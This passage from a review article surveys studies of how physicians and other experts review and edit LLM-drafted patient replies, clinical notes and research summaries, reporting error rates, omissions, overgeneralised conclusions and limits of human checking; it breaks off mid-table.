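Biro and colleagues suspect that the physicians grew less watchful because most of the drafts were fine. If so, doctors with a better tool may miss a larger share of errors, since they would see flawed drafts less often than the 4 in 18 used in this study. On the other hand, doctors may catch more errors in practice than they did here, where no real patient was at risk and the physicians couldn't draw on years of knowing the person who wrote to them.

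Every message came with a draft, so the experiment also can't show how many physicians would have recognised ketoacidosis from the message alone. If only a quarter would have, the draft did no harm in that case. This explanation fits the misspelt drug and the old vaccination advice less well, because both errors were visible in the draft.

In everyday use, clinicians also ignore most drafts, and a draft that nobody uses can't pass on its errors. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists three studies in working clinics that reported how often staff used the drafts, with rates from 12% to 36%. Biro and colleagues' result is therefore best read as showing what happens to a flawed draft once a doctor has decided to work from it.

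### How drafts change what doctors tell patients

A doctor can also remove every false statement from a draft and still give different advice than she would have given unaided. For *The effect of using a large language model*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 100 questions from invented cancer patients and draft a reply to each. An oncologist checked the questions. Six radiation oncologists first wrote their own replies to messages, then edited drafts until they were fit to send. Each handled 26 cases, and their survey answers gave 156 ratings of the drafts.

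In 11 of the 156 ratings (7.1%), the oncologist thought the draft could cause severe harm if sent unedited, and in one (0.6%) that it could cause death. These percentages are of ratings, not drafts, because 56 drafts had two raters. Most of the harmful drafts were wrong about how urgent the problem was or failed to convey its urgency. Biro and colleagues' drafts about a blood clot and ketoacidosis had the same fault. Chen and colleagues don't report whether the edited versions were safe, although oncologists would presumably correct a draft they considered dangerous.

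The replies the oncologists wrote themselves averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169, and the edited drafts 160. Two other physicians helped sort the content of all the replies into ten categories, such as education and instructions to come in for an examination. The mix of categories in the edited drafts was statistically indistinguishable from the mix in the unedited drafts (p = .81) and clearly different from the mix in the oncologists' own replies (p < .0001). Compared with the oncologists' own replies, the unedited drafts less often included instructions to come in, urgently or otherwise, or statements of what the doctor would do next. They more often included explanations and suggestions for what patients could do for themselves.

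Some of this may be an improvement, because 34 words leave little room for explanation. But whether a patient needs to be seen is a medical decision, and the draft seems to have influenced it. Chen and colleagues conclude that the oncologists may have adopted the model's assessment instead of using the model to phrase their own.

The replies also became more alike. Agreement between oncologists on what a reply should contain rose from 0.10 to 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two people who lightly edit the same text will agree whether or not it is right, though Chen and colleagues list consistency as a possible benefit. Danielle Bitterman, the study's senior author, says in Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems* that a human in the loop is essential but "isn't a single solution".

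### Estimating how much doctors would have to edit

A team at Dartmouth College used the gap between drafts and doctors' own replies to estimate editing work. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, trained a small LLM to match the sentences of a draft with those of a clinician's reply to the same message. Precision is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep. Recall is the share of her own reply that the draft already covers. The score combines them:

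score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a draft has ten sentences, the clinician's reply has five, and two of them match. Precision is 0.2, recall is 0.4 and the score is about 0.27. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret the score as the share of editing the draft saves. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt describing what clinicians' replies usually contain, scored 0.26, so they expect its drafts to reduce editing by about 26%.

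When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another clinician, it also scored low, at 0.24. Much of the gap between drafts and replies therefore comes from doctors answering the same message differently, so a low score doesn't mean that the draft was wrong.

The researchers compared drafts with replies that clinicians had written independently, so nobody edited a draft in this study. The 26% figure is based on replies to 100 partly synthetic messages, which clinicians had written for the study. Most of the 146,000 real conversations that the team collected served as training data. The method also assumes that a doctor deletes every sentence she wouldn't have written herself. Chen and colleagues' oncologists didn't do this, since their edited replies were almost five times as long as the ones they wrote unaided. The score is therefore a better estimate of the changes a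 doctor would need to make for a draft to say what she would have said unaided than of the changes she will actually make.

Dartmouth's announcement of the study, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), says that physicians may spend more time editing replies than writing them. This is possible, but the study did not measure time, and the announcement lists actual editing time as future work. The announcement also says that adapting the AI to individual physicians can reduce editing by 26%. In the paper, 26% is the total reduction from using the best model's drafts, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet reached 25% without adaptation.

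Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, says in the announcement that physicians he works with save about a quarter of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that a draft helps substantially only if the doctor edits less than 30% of it. Measurements from working clinics are less encouraging. In one randomised trial in Hu and colleagues' review, physicians who had drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying, and they sent longer messages.

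Better models should reduce the editing. Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, asked six clinicians to rate drafts for 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. On a four-point scale of expected editing effort, Epic's drafts averaged 2.38, and those from a hospital-run system using Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 1.41. The researchers didn't measure editing time or establish that the drafts were safe. If Biro and colleagues are right about watchfulness, doctors will most easily miss errors in drafts that rarely need changes.

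### What doctors change in drafted visit notes

A visit note is a summary of a conversation. Many clinics now use an "ambient scribe", which records the consultation, turns the speech into text and has an LLM write the note for the doctor to edit and sign. Both the transcription and the LLM can introduce errors. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of these tools, describes a test in which speech software turned an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day into at least ten minutes. An LLM given only the transcript has little chance of correcting this. The doctor was in the room and may remember what was said, an advantage over the physicians who answered Biro and colleagues' fictitious patients.

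In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared drafts with the final text in 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. The drafts came from two commercial AI scribes, and the notes covered 33 specialties. The researchers grouped the changes into 713 passages and classified each by subject, allowing more than one subject per passage.

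| What the edit concerned | Share of edited passages |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% |
| Medical history | 18.9% |
| Swapping lay words and medical terms | 7.2% |
| How certain a statement sounds | 4.1% |

Most of the edits concerned clinical content. One clinician changed a hospital admission to an emergency department visit, and others corrected drug names and doses. A few edits changed how certain a statement was, such as "due to" becoming "likely due to", and these could matter a good deal. In one note, after a negative test, a clinician replaced a stated diagnosis of dermatomyositis, an inflammatory muscle and skin disease, with a suspected drug reaction.

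Guo and colleagues had no recordings and did not check whether the drafts or the edits were correct. If a doctor added a dose to a note, the change may have corrected an error, or the doctor may never have said the dose aloud, as with many of the edits that Jeong and colleagues examined. Guo and colleagues also chose only notes that clinicians had edited. Their study is a good guide to what doctors care about in a note, but it can't show what doctors overlooked.

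### A pilot with 7,545 notes

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis in 2024, in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. The physicians themselves rated 356 of the drafts for errors and scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it.

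| Error in the draft | Drafts with the error | Drafts in which it scored 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Something said in the visit but wrongly included or attributed | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Errors with a score of 4 or 5 appeared in 19 drafts, or 5.3% of those rated. One draft told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan, and another left out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed. If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts would have contained an error this serious before review.

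The number of errors that remained after review is unknown. The physicians rated drafts of their own visit notes, usually on the same day, so the survey contains only the errors they noticed. Any error they overlooked would probably also stay in the note. Most of the physicians rated fewer drafts than the hospital had asked for, and all had volunteered to try the tool.

The scribe's maker supplied figures on editing for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. They may still have checked the untouched notes, since they found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they rated. But the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across individual physicians, and differences in draft quality would not easily explain such a wide range.

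The ear, nose and throat specialists gave perfect scores to all 26 drafts they rated, yet they changed a median of 34% of the words in the 21 notes with editing figures, about four times as much as the family doctors. There were only three of these specialists, and the two sets of notes may not overlap, but the specialists seem to have been rewriting to their own taste, as some of Lai and colleagues' freelancers did. Taylor and colleagues suggest watching for changes in how many notes go unedited as a sign of falling vigilance. This seems more useful for following one doctor over time than for comparing doctors.

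British general practitioners also vary in how many of their drafted notes they correct. In the survey *Ambient AI in primary care*, 41% of the 141 doctors who used such tools said they corrected nearly all of their drafted notes, while 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. In the same survey, 44% reported errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation.

### The fall from 63.6% to 7.8%

O'Kane and colleagues give a much more reassuring figure, writing that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% in notes produced by speech recognition. The figure appears in a discussion of doctors checking AI-generated drafts, so a reader could easily mistake it for evidence about LLMs.

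In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) studied 217 notes that physicians in Boston and Colorado had dictated in 2016, years before hospitals had LLMs. Software turned the dictation into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the physician then reviewed and signed it. The researchers made a careful transcript of each recording and compared all three versions with it. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone would read the note.

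| Version | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The percentages are shares of notes with at least one such error. Transcriptionists reduced the number of errors by 91% (from 468 to 41) before physicians saw the text, and physicians then reduced the remaining errors by 49% (from 41 to 21). These are net figures, since either group could also have added errors.

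The transcriptionists were trained for the work and could listen to the recording. The physicians took a median of 23 hours to sign after the text came back, and some took months. A few evidently didn't read the text closely. When transcriptionists couldn't make out a word, they left a blank between question marks for the physician to fill in. The marks were still there in 16 signed notes, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant.

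Speech recognition also makes more visible errors. It wrote "cereal high resolution anoscopy" where the physician had said "serial", which no attentive reader would accept. An LLM is more likely to write a fluent sentence with a wrong fact in it. With dictation, the physician also chooses what goes in the note. The fall to 7.8% is good evidence that professional transcriptionists catch dictation errors, but it doesn't show that doctors catch most of the errors in an LLM's summary.

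### Why omissions escape review

When a draft omits something, like the blood thinner in the invented draft, the reviewer has no statement to check. O'Kane and colleagues point out that she has to recognise what is absent. To do that thoroughly from the source, she has to redo much of the summary herself.

The draft reply in Biro and colleagues' ketoacidosis case could pass a sentence-by-sentence check, because its advice about stomach viruses may be sound for a child who has one. The physician can catch the error only by returning to the parent's message and making her own diagnosis, and by then she has already read a different one in the draft.

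Drafted replies are especially likely to leave out questions. In Seegmiller and colleagues' data, clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and about medication in 30%, compared with 2% and 5% for models without special prompting or training. These models gave a medical assessment in 89% of replies, compared with the clinicians' 34%, so they tended to offer an answer where a doctor would first have asked for more information. In an example from Dartmouth's announcement, a 32-year-old woman on a drug for acid reflux was worried about constant nausea. Her physician deleted the draft's statement that the medication might take some adjustment in diet and asked whether she could be pregnant.

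Several reviewers in a row can miss a very short omission. In one note that Zhou and colleagues studied, the physician had prescribed the opioid oxycodone every four hours as needed for pain. The software dropped the abbreviation for "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician restored it. The sentence in the signed note looks complete but reads as an order for regular doses.

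The numbers weakly support the same conclusion. Physicians corrected 24% of the missing-word errors that transcriptionists had left in, and 32% of the other errors they had left in. In Biro and colleagues' experiment, five physicians caught the ketoacidosis error and about seven caught each of the other errors, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Doctors notice many omissions when they know the case. The clinicians in Guo and colleagues' sample inserted text more often than they deleted it (556 insertions and 393 deletions), and omissions were the error that Taylor and colleagues' physicians reported most. Those physicians had seen the patient, usually a few hours earlier. They also had to answer a survey question about whether the draft left out "information that you would have included", which ordinary editing doesn't require. Adding that question to the signing screen would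 be easy, although a busy doctor could click past it.

When Taylor and colleagues' physicians did notice errors, they scored 22% of the hallucinations (9 of 41) and 11% of the omissions (7 of 64) as 4 or 5 for potential harm. Similarly, O'Kane and colleagues report that in Asgari and colleagues' research on clinical notes, 44% of the hallucinated sentences and 16.7% of the omissions could have caused major harm. But the physicians in the pilot could score only the omissions they had thought of. A model may leave out a fact important enough to change the diagnosis, and a doctor who does not recognise the fact's importance may not notice that it is missing. A hospital might therefore be wrong to conclude from these figures that its doctors should concentrate on false statements.

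## Experts correcting summaries of research papers

A summary of a research paper can leave out the few words that limit a conclusion, such as the dose or the length of the trial. The sentence still looks complete but makes a stronger claim, and a reader from outside the field may see nothing wrong with it.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, give an example from a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide. The original abstract concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary by LLaMA 3.3, an open model from Meta, described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It left out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and added a claim about safety, which the original conclusion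 didn't mention.

### Conclusions that are too general

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs, based on 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They called a conclusion generalised if it described a whole category without a quantity ("parental warmth is protective"), used the present tense for a result, or recommended an action. Two people classified every text. A third, who didn't know where the summaries came from, classified 100 of the texts and largely agreed with the first two (0.79 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect).

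Medical experts had also summarised the 100 articles for other doctors in NEJM Journal Watch. The researchers compared these summaries with 600 by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek. They report that the models' summaries were almost five times as likely as the experts' to contain a generalised conclusion. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect.

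The "five times" is a ratio of odds (4.85), which sounds larger than the difference in the number of summaries:

odds = share with a generalised conclusion ÷ share without one

For example, if 30% of the experts' summaries had such a conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 68% of the models' summaries did, a little over twice as many. That ratio is an average, and it varied widely between models, from about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo to 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek.

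A generalised conclusion can still be correct. One trial found that coffee "did not result in" significantly more extra heartbeats of a certain kind, and ChatGPT wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. The change of tense makes this a generalisation, though few doctors would object. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't judge whether the evidence supported the broader claims, which would have required an expert on each subject. The Journal Watch authors were also writing for specialists, while nobody told the models who their readers were.

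The results for the 100 medical abstracts show how much depended on the model and the prompt:

| Text | Generalised conclusion, simple prompt | Generalised conclusion, prompt asking for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
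| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |

Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion overall. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test that explanation. At a temperature of 0, which makes the output less random, the odds were 76% lower than at 0.7, though many chat applications don't let users change this setting.

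The paper recommends Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. That is fair for the older versions, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet generalised twice as often as the abstracts. It did so in only one summary fewer than ChatGPT-4.5, which the paper lists among the models that overgeneralise. Neither model's result (p = .064 and p = .047, respectively) met the threshold of .025 that the researchers had set for this analysis.

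All these models date from March 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may do better, but *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests that the tendency has lasted. In that study, LLMs rated scientific conclusions, including ones phrased as claims about whole categories, higher than laypeople and scientists did. ChatGPT-5 preferred such phrasing for reporting science, while the human respondents disliked it. A model with this preference would be a poor choice for finding overgeneralised conclusions in other models' summaries.

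### Simplified summaries for readers from other fields

Experts can also correct a summary after its intended readers have marked what they don't understand. Im and Färber (2026) tried this in *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries*, using expert-written summaries of well-known papers in computational linguistics. GPT-4o-mini first rewrote the summaries in simpler language.

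In the first phase, readers from other scientific and technical fields saw each original next to its simplified version, in random order. They marked difficult sentences and words and compared the two versions. In 73 of 92 comparisons, they found the simplified version easier to understand, and in 70 they found its sentences simpler. They were less sure which sounded more natural, finding no difference in 42 comparisons and favouring the original in 14. They most often marked long strings of nouns, unexplained abbreviations and specialist terms as difficult.

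In the second phase, graduate students and researchers in computer science received both versions and the readers' marks. Their instructions were to keep technical terms where accuracy required them, preserve the strength and scope of each claim, and shorten sentences where possible. They finished 47 of the 92 summaries. One was about COMLEX, a dictionary of English for use by computer programs:

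| Original summary | GPT-4o-mini's version | Expert's edit |
|---|---|---|
| "computational lexicon" | "computer-based dictionary" | "computational lexicon" |
| "syntactic information" | "grammar information" | "syntactic information" |
| errors can be "measured and controlled" | "find and fix these mistakes" | "methods for their measurement and control" |
| "not suitable to use in generation directly" | "not easy to use them for creating new sentences directly" | "not directly suitable for generating new sentences" |

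The first two changes restore the field's terms. The other two matter more, because "fix" is a stronger claim than "control", and "not easy" is a weaker one than "not suitable". The expert also kept the model's useful explanation that "generation" means producing new sentences.

In another summary, GPT-4o-mini changed an F1 score of 86.6% to "an accuracy of 86.6%" and added that the program had done "quite well". Accuracy is a different measure from F1, but a chemist who found the simplified version easier to read would have little reason to suspect a mistake.

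### Why automatic scores favoured the unedited text

Im and Färber scored both simplified versions of the 47 summaries automatically. BLEU and BERTScore measure how similar a text is to the original summary. BLEU looks for shared words and short phrases, while BERTScore compares the words' meanings as a language model represents them. The Flesch-Kincaid formulas estimate reading difficulty from word and sentence length.

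| Score | GPT-4o-mini's version | After expert editing |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU (higher means closer to the original) | 0.949 | 0.349 |
| BERTScore (higher means closer to the original) | 0.991 | 0.903 |
| School grade needed to read it | 12.1 | 13.0 |
| Reading ease (higher means easier) | 48.5 | 40.9 |

The unedited version did better on every score, but none of them measures whether a statement is true. An invented example shows how a similarity score can penalise a good correction:

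If a paper states, "The drug did not lower blood pressure," and the draft summary reads, "The drug did lower blood pressure," an expert might correct the draft to "Blood pressure was no lower in patients on the drug."

All six words of the false draft appear in the source, but only five of the correction's ten do. The draft therefore scores higher on a measure based on shared words. An exact copy of the source would get a perfect score, even though the aim is to make a difficult text easier.

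Comparing the text with another person's summary instead of the source doesn't solve this, because two good writers will choose different words. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), a study of LLMs as judges of summaries, measured overlap against one human summary per document. It lists using only one as a limitation and suggests collecting several.

Readability formulas have a similar weakness. GPT-4o-mini changed "approximately 38,000" headwords to "about 38,000", and the expert changed it back. The longer word worsens the text's readability score, though in this case it is no more accurate.

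The BLEU score of 0.949 is also surprisingly high. GPT-4o-mini reworded most of the COMLEX summary, so the average could be that high only if the model left most of the other summaries nearly unchanged. But then readers would be unlikely to find the simplified versions so much easier. Either the 47 edited summaries were unusual or there was an error in the calculation.

It is unknown whether the experts' edits improved the summaries, because the readers from the first phase never saw the edited versions. The experts may have restored some terms that those readers had marked as difficult. No one counted errors or overgeneralised conclusions before and after editing, although Peters and Chin-Yee's classification would have suited this. Im and Färber acknowledge that the edited versions still need independent readers, and they offer the corpus for training and testing other systems.

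### Editing the text or describing the fault

An expert who wants the dulaglutide summary to mention that the trial lasted 26 weeks can tell the model in a message and get a new summary, or type the words into the sentence herself and let the model continue from there. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared these methods in *In-Place Feedback*.

When an expert asks for a correction in a message, the model rewrites the whole summary while the faulty version stays in the conversation. With in-place feedback, the expert corrects the passage directly in the model's text and deletes any later text that depends on it. The model then treats the corrected text as its own and generates only the rest. Because the edit removes the faulty passage from the conversation, the model can't copy from it.

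The researchers recruited 15 people who had each written at least one research paper in English. Each participant chose papers they knew well, and Gemma 3, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, summarised part of each paper at the length they wanted. The participants then improved the summary in three modes: messages only, in-place feedback only, and a mixed mode where they could choose either for each correction. They worked on up to three papers in 90 minutes, and the order of the modes varied.

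After each mode, participants rated the result and the process from 1 to 10. In-place feedback scored higher than messages for satisfaction with the final summary, for how well the model adopted corrections, for leaving good passages alone and for improving things the expert hadn't mentioned. The largest difference was in fatigue. The mixed mode scored best on every measure.

The participants' comments explain much of the difference in fatigue. When they gave feedback through messages, they complained that the model repeated mistakes after correction and that "previously accepted edits are undone", so they had to reread the whole summary every time. With in-place feedback, they only had to reread the text after the correction, although that is nearly the whole summary if the error is in the first sentence. Some participants noticed that later sentences changed slightly.

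Messages worked better when people knew what they wanted but not how to phrase it. In the mixed mode, people often reorganised the summary with messages first and then corrected details in place. The only drawback they mentioned was having to decide which method to use each time.

The participants rated summaries they had edited themselves, and nobody else judged the final versions or checked them against the papers. Each participant also worked on the same material in all three modes, so by the second round they already knew many of its faults. Varying the order spreads this advantage across the modes but doesn't remove it. It would have been useful to include a fourth mode in which the expert corrected the summary by hand and the model wrote nothing more. That may be the quickest way to fix a wrong number or add a missing "in mice", and it can't introduce new errors elsewhere.

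Choi and colleagues also report better answers on maths, science, coding and logic problems, but in those tests GPT-5-mini acted as the expert. On a set of difficult science questions, a small version of Gemma reached 53% correct after nine rounds of in-place feedback and 27% after nine rounds of messages. The gap was narrower for the larger Gemma model that the participants used, at 59% against 52% after four rounds. One wrong step in a calculation can spoil all the later ones, so removing it helps a great deal. The sentences of a summary depend less on one another, so the benefit may be smaller there.

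### Expert comments with an LLM doing the rewriting

Experts can also leave all the rewriting to a model. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal, 2026) describes a test of this at Microsoft. The texts were business briefs about companies, written by LLMs with web access, so the results apply only indirectly to research papers.

For each of 520 questions, such as how a company's strategy had changed, finance professionals compared three answers from different models. They chose the best one and wrote down what they liked and what would improve it. In total, 411 people contributed 3,853 critiques. An LLM then revised the answers to 419 of the questions in two ways, once using the experts' written comments and once when it was given only the winner of the vote and had to infer what made that answer better.

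Another 100 professionals rated the results for the 50 questions on which the first group had agreed most. They didn't know which version was which.

| Version | Average rating (1–10) | Questions on which it was rated best (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer with the most votes | 6.87 | 18 |
| Revised using written comments | 7.33 | 22 |
| Revised using votes only | 7.29 | 10 |

Both revisions were significantly better than the original, but they didn't differ significantly from each other (p = .70). The written comments therefore added little to the average rating. The experiment didn't include a version that an LLM revised without expert help, so a second pass by the model may account for much of the improvement.

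The comments may have had too little detail to do more. Suggestions for improvement averaged 12 words, and almost a third were blank or no longer than five words. In the pilot round, the most common requests were for better headings (20% of evaluations) and for summaries or tables (18%). An expert can make a brief easier to use by asking for a table without checking any of the brief's numbers.

Weak originals gained the most from revision, by up to 4 points, while those that had scored 9 or 10 lost an average of 2.2. Ling and colleagues blame needless restructuring and suggest revising only answers below a certain quality. Some of this pattern is a statistical artefact, because if raters happen to score an original too generously, almost any revision will look worse. Still, the original had the highest rating on 18 of the 50 questions, so revising everything by default seems unwise.

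The method saves experts a lot of time. The researchers estimate that an expert needs two to four hours to write such a brief. In the main round, critiquing took roughly 15 to 20 minutes per question, with about seven critiques at two to three minutes each. But the researchers warn that the revising LLM can introduce hallucinations, and that the method doesn't suit tasks requiring precise facts or numbers unless someone checks them separately. Summaries of clinical trials would need that separate check.

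### Which abstracts readers prefer

Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, asked 69 people with a background in machine learning to judge abstracts of papers in their field. The papers dated from before ChatGPT's release, so people had almost certainly written the original abstracts. Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, wrote a second version from the full paper and a third, labeled "LLM-edited", by revising the original abstract. This editing is the reverse of an expert correcting a model's draft.

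For each of three papers, participants rated one version of the abstract in detail, then saw all three versions and chose a favourite. They chose the LLM-edited version 45% of the time, compared with 27–28% for each of the others. But this preference came mostly from participants who had been told how each version was written, who chose the edited one 55% of the time. When authorship was hidden, participants showed no significant preference.

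The ratings of trust, on a scale from −2 to 2, also depended on the labels:

| Version | Authorship disclosed | Authorship hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written, then LLM-edited | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Human-written | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| LLM-generated | 0.54 | 0.51 |

With authorship hidden, none of the scores differed significantly from neutral, so their order may be due to chance. Participants identified the version correctly in 35 of 98 cases, about as often as if they had guessed at random, and took 20 of the 33 fully generated abstracts for human writing. One attributed a generated abstract to "a well educated researcher". The apparent preference for collaboration between people and LLMs may therefore reflect what these readers approve of more than the texts themselves.

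Even a strong preference under blinded conditions wouldn't show that an abstract was accurate, because the participants judged the abstracts without the papers. Akpinar and colleagues excluded two cases in which someone had recognised the paper. A reader comparing three abstracts may notice that they disagree but can't tell which is right. Many participants wanted more figures and measurements in the LLM-edited abstracts, but the model had edited these without seeing the paper, so it could only have added missing results by inventing them.

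Asking for a single overall preference makes the problem worse. Liu and colleagues point out that people may reward a fluent summary even if it covers too little of the source. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that such preferences helped cause overgeneralisation, because the people who rate answers during training may favour confident, widely applicable ones over careful ones. They didn't test this, but it is plausible, since many readers would probably choose "an effective and safe treatment option" over a sentence that mentions two doses, a placebo and a time limit.

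## How well people find false sentences in a summary

A single overall verdict is also a poor way to find out whether a summary is true. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) reports that people asked whether a whole summary is faithful, meaning that the source supports it, tend to pass one that is only mostly right. These people only had to judge the text, whereas the physicians who missed about two thirds of the planted errors in drafted messages had replies to finish.

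### One false sentence in ten

By the usual definition, a summary is faithful only if the source supports every sentence in it. Suppose a checker gives each supported sentence a 1 and each unsupported sentence a 0, and a summary of ten sentences contains one that is false:

average = (9 × 1 + 1 × 0) ÷ 10 = 0.9

minimum = 0

The strict definition scores a summary by its lowest-scoring sentence, so a summary with nine true sentences and one false one fails. A reader who judges by general impression does something closer to averaging the sentences, and an average of 0.9 looks like a pass. If the false sentence tells a patient to keep taking a blood thinner she should stop, the nine true ones don't make up for it.

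Zhang and colleagues tested whether people's verdicts on a summary are closer to the average of its sentence scores or to the minimum. They used four collections in which people had labelled each summary faithful or unfaithful but had not labelled its sentences. Five open LLMs, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, scored every sentence separately. For each LLM, the researchers measured how strongly the average and the minimum correlated with the labels. If people called a summary unfaithful whenever it had an unfaithful sentence, and the LLMs made no mistakes, the minimum would match the labels perfectly and the average would match less well.

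The average correlated better with the labels than the minimum did for all five judges in two of the collections, and for three of the five in the other two. With the largest judge, Qwen3-32B, the correlations in the biggest collection were 0.47 for the average and 0.39 for the minimum. In another collection, they were 0.41 and 0.40.

Mistakes by the judges could produce the same pattern, because one false alarm sets the minimum to 0 but barely changes the average. A judge that misjudges 10% of sentences would pass every sentence of a flawless ten-sentence summary only about a third of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Zhang and colleagues calculated the highest error rates their test could tolerate, and labelled 492 sentences by hand to estimate the judges' actual error rates. Qwen3-32B misjudged about 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the collection, and the worst judge misjudged up to about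 29%. All these estimates were below the limits. Zhang and colleagues say that the margins of error were too, but their own figures contradict this. For one collection, AggreFact-CNN, the limit is 17.5%, and the margins for all five judges extend past 20%.

### What the recheck confirmed

Rereading the flagged sentences gives more direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues called a summary suspicious if it was labeled "faithful" but each of the five judges had flagged at least one sentence in it as false. They took up to 25 suspicious summaries from each collection and checked each sentence that all five judges had flagged, comparing it with the source.

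| Collection | Share of "faithful" summaries that were suspicious | Flagged sentences rechecked | Confirmed as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 13 | 10 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 28 | 22 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 10 | 5 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 14% | 27 | 24 (89%) |

The paper's authors rechecked the 78 flagged sentences themselves. They confirmed 61, found 6 to be faithful and could not decide about 11. They hid the original labels but judged only flagged sentences, so they knew that five models had flagged each one. Mixing in some unflagged sentences would have made the recheck more convincing.

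The errors are real, but the two highest shares are weak evidence of how people judge summaries. AggreFact-Other consists mostly of answers to questions, and software split it into sentences so badly that the researchers could not judge 54% of a sample. HaluEval labels the summaries that originally came with news articles "faithful" and altered versions "unfaithful", so its labels depend on where a text came from rather than on a reader's judgment. Some of these summaries contain leftover text from a website's menus.

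AggreFact-CNN has the lowest share, possibly because of how people labelled it. They marked errors in some summaries word by word or sentence by sentence, while others counted as faithful only if every rater gave them the top mark. This suggests that closer checking works, although the judges may also have missed errors in this collection. The researchers found a mixture of true and false sentences in 28% of a sample of 25 summaries, while the judges' average across the whole collection was 14%.

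The study also can't show whether a reader noticed a false sentence and accepted it anyway or never noticed it. A reader who accepted it needs a stricter instruction, while one who missed it needs a procedure that makes her check each sentence. Zhang and colleagues suspect that strict checking is too demanding, which would make the procedure more useful.

Even a single sentence can be too much to check reliably at once. In two further collections, people had labelled sentences one at a time. Zhang and colleagues had an LLM split these sentences into about five claims each. The five judges agreed that at least one claim was unsupported in 13.9% of the sentences people had accepted in one collection and 9.8% in the other. The researchers reread 20 of these sentences and confirmed an error in 9. One gave a resolution's number as 20-0386 instead of 21-0386. In another, a resolution had passed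 unanimously, but the source had only "the ayes have it", which establishes a majority.

*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) gives similar evidence from DeFacto, a collection of summaries that people had already checked and corrected. An LLM suggested possible errors, and the researchers accepted or rejected each one. They found errors in 128 of the 500 summaries (26%) that the first readers had labelled consistent with the source.

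People also mark errors that aren't there. For *Real-World Summarization* (2025), 124 crowd workers marked errors in short texts written from longer descriptions. Only 24% passed the attention checks. Experts checked a sample of the marked passages and found no error in slightly over half. The researchers suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a fact in the source marked it as false.

### Highlights make checking faster and less strict

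If searching is the difficulty, highlights that link each statement to its source should help. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) tested this with arithmetic and reading-comprehension questions, not summaries. In its method, highlighted chain of thought, an LLM repeats the question with tags around the key facts, then writes its reasoning with matching tags around the facts it uses. The reader sees the tagged words as coloured highlights.

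The researchers collected 120 such answers, half of them wrong, and made a second set by removing the highlights. Each of 63 students judged ten answers, either all with highlights or all without, and had at most two minutes per answer.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
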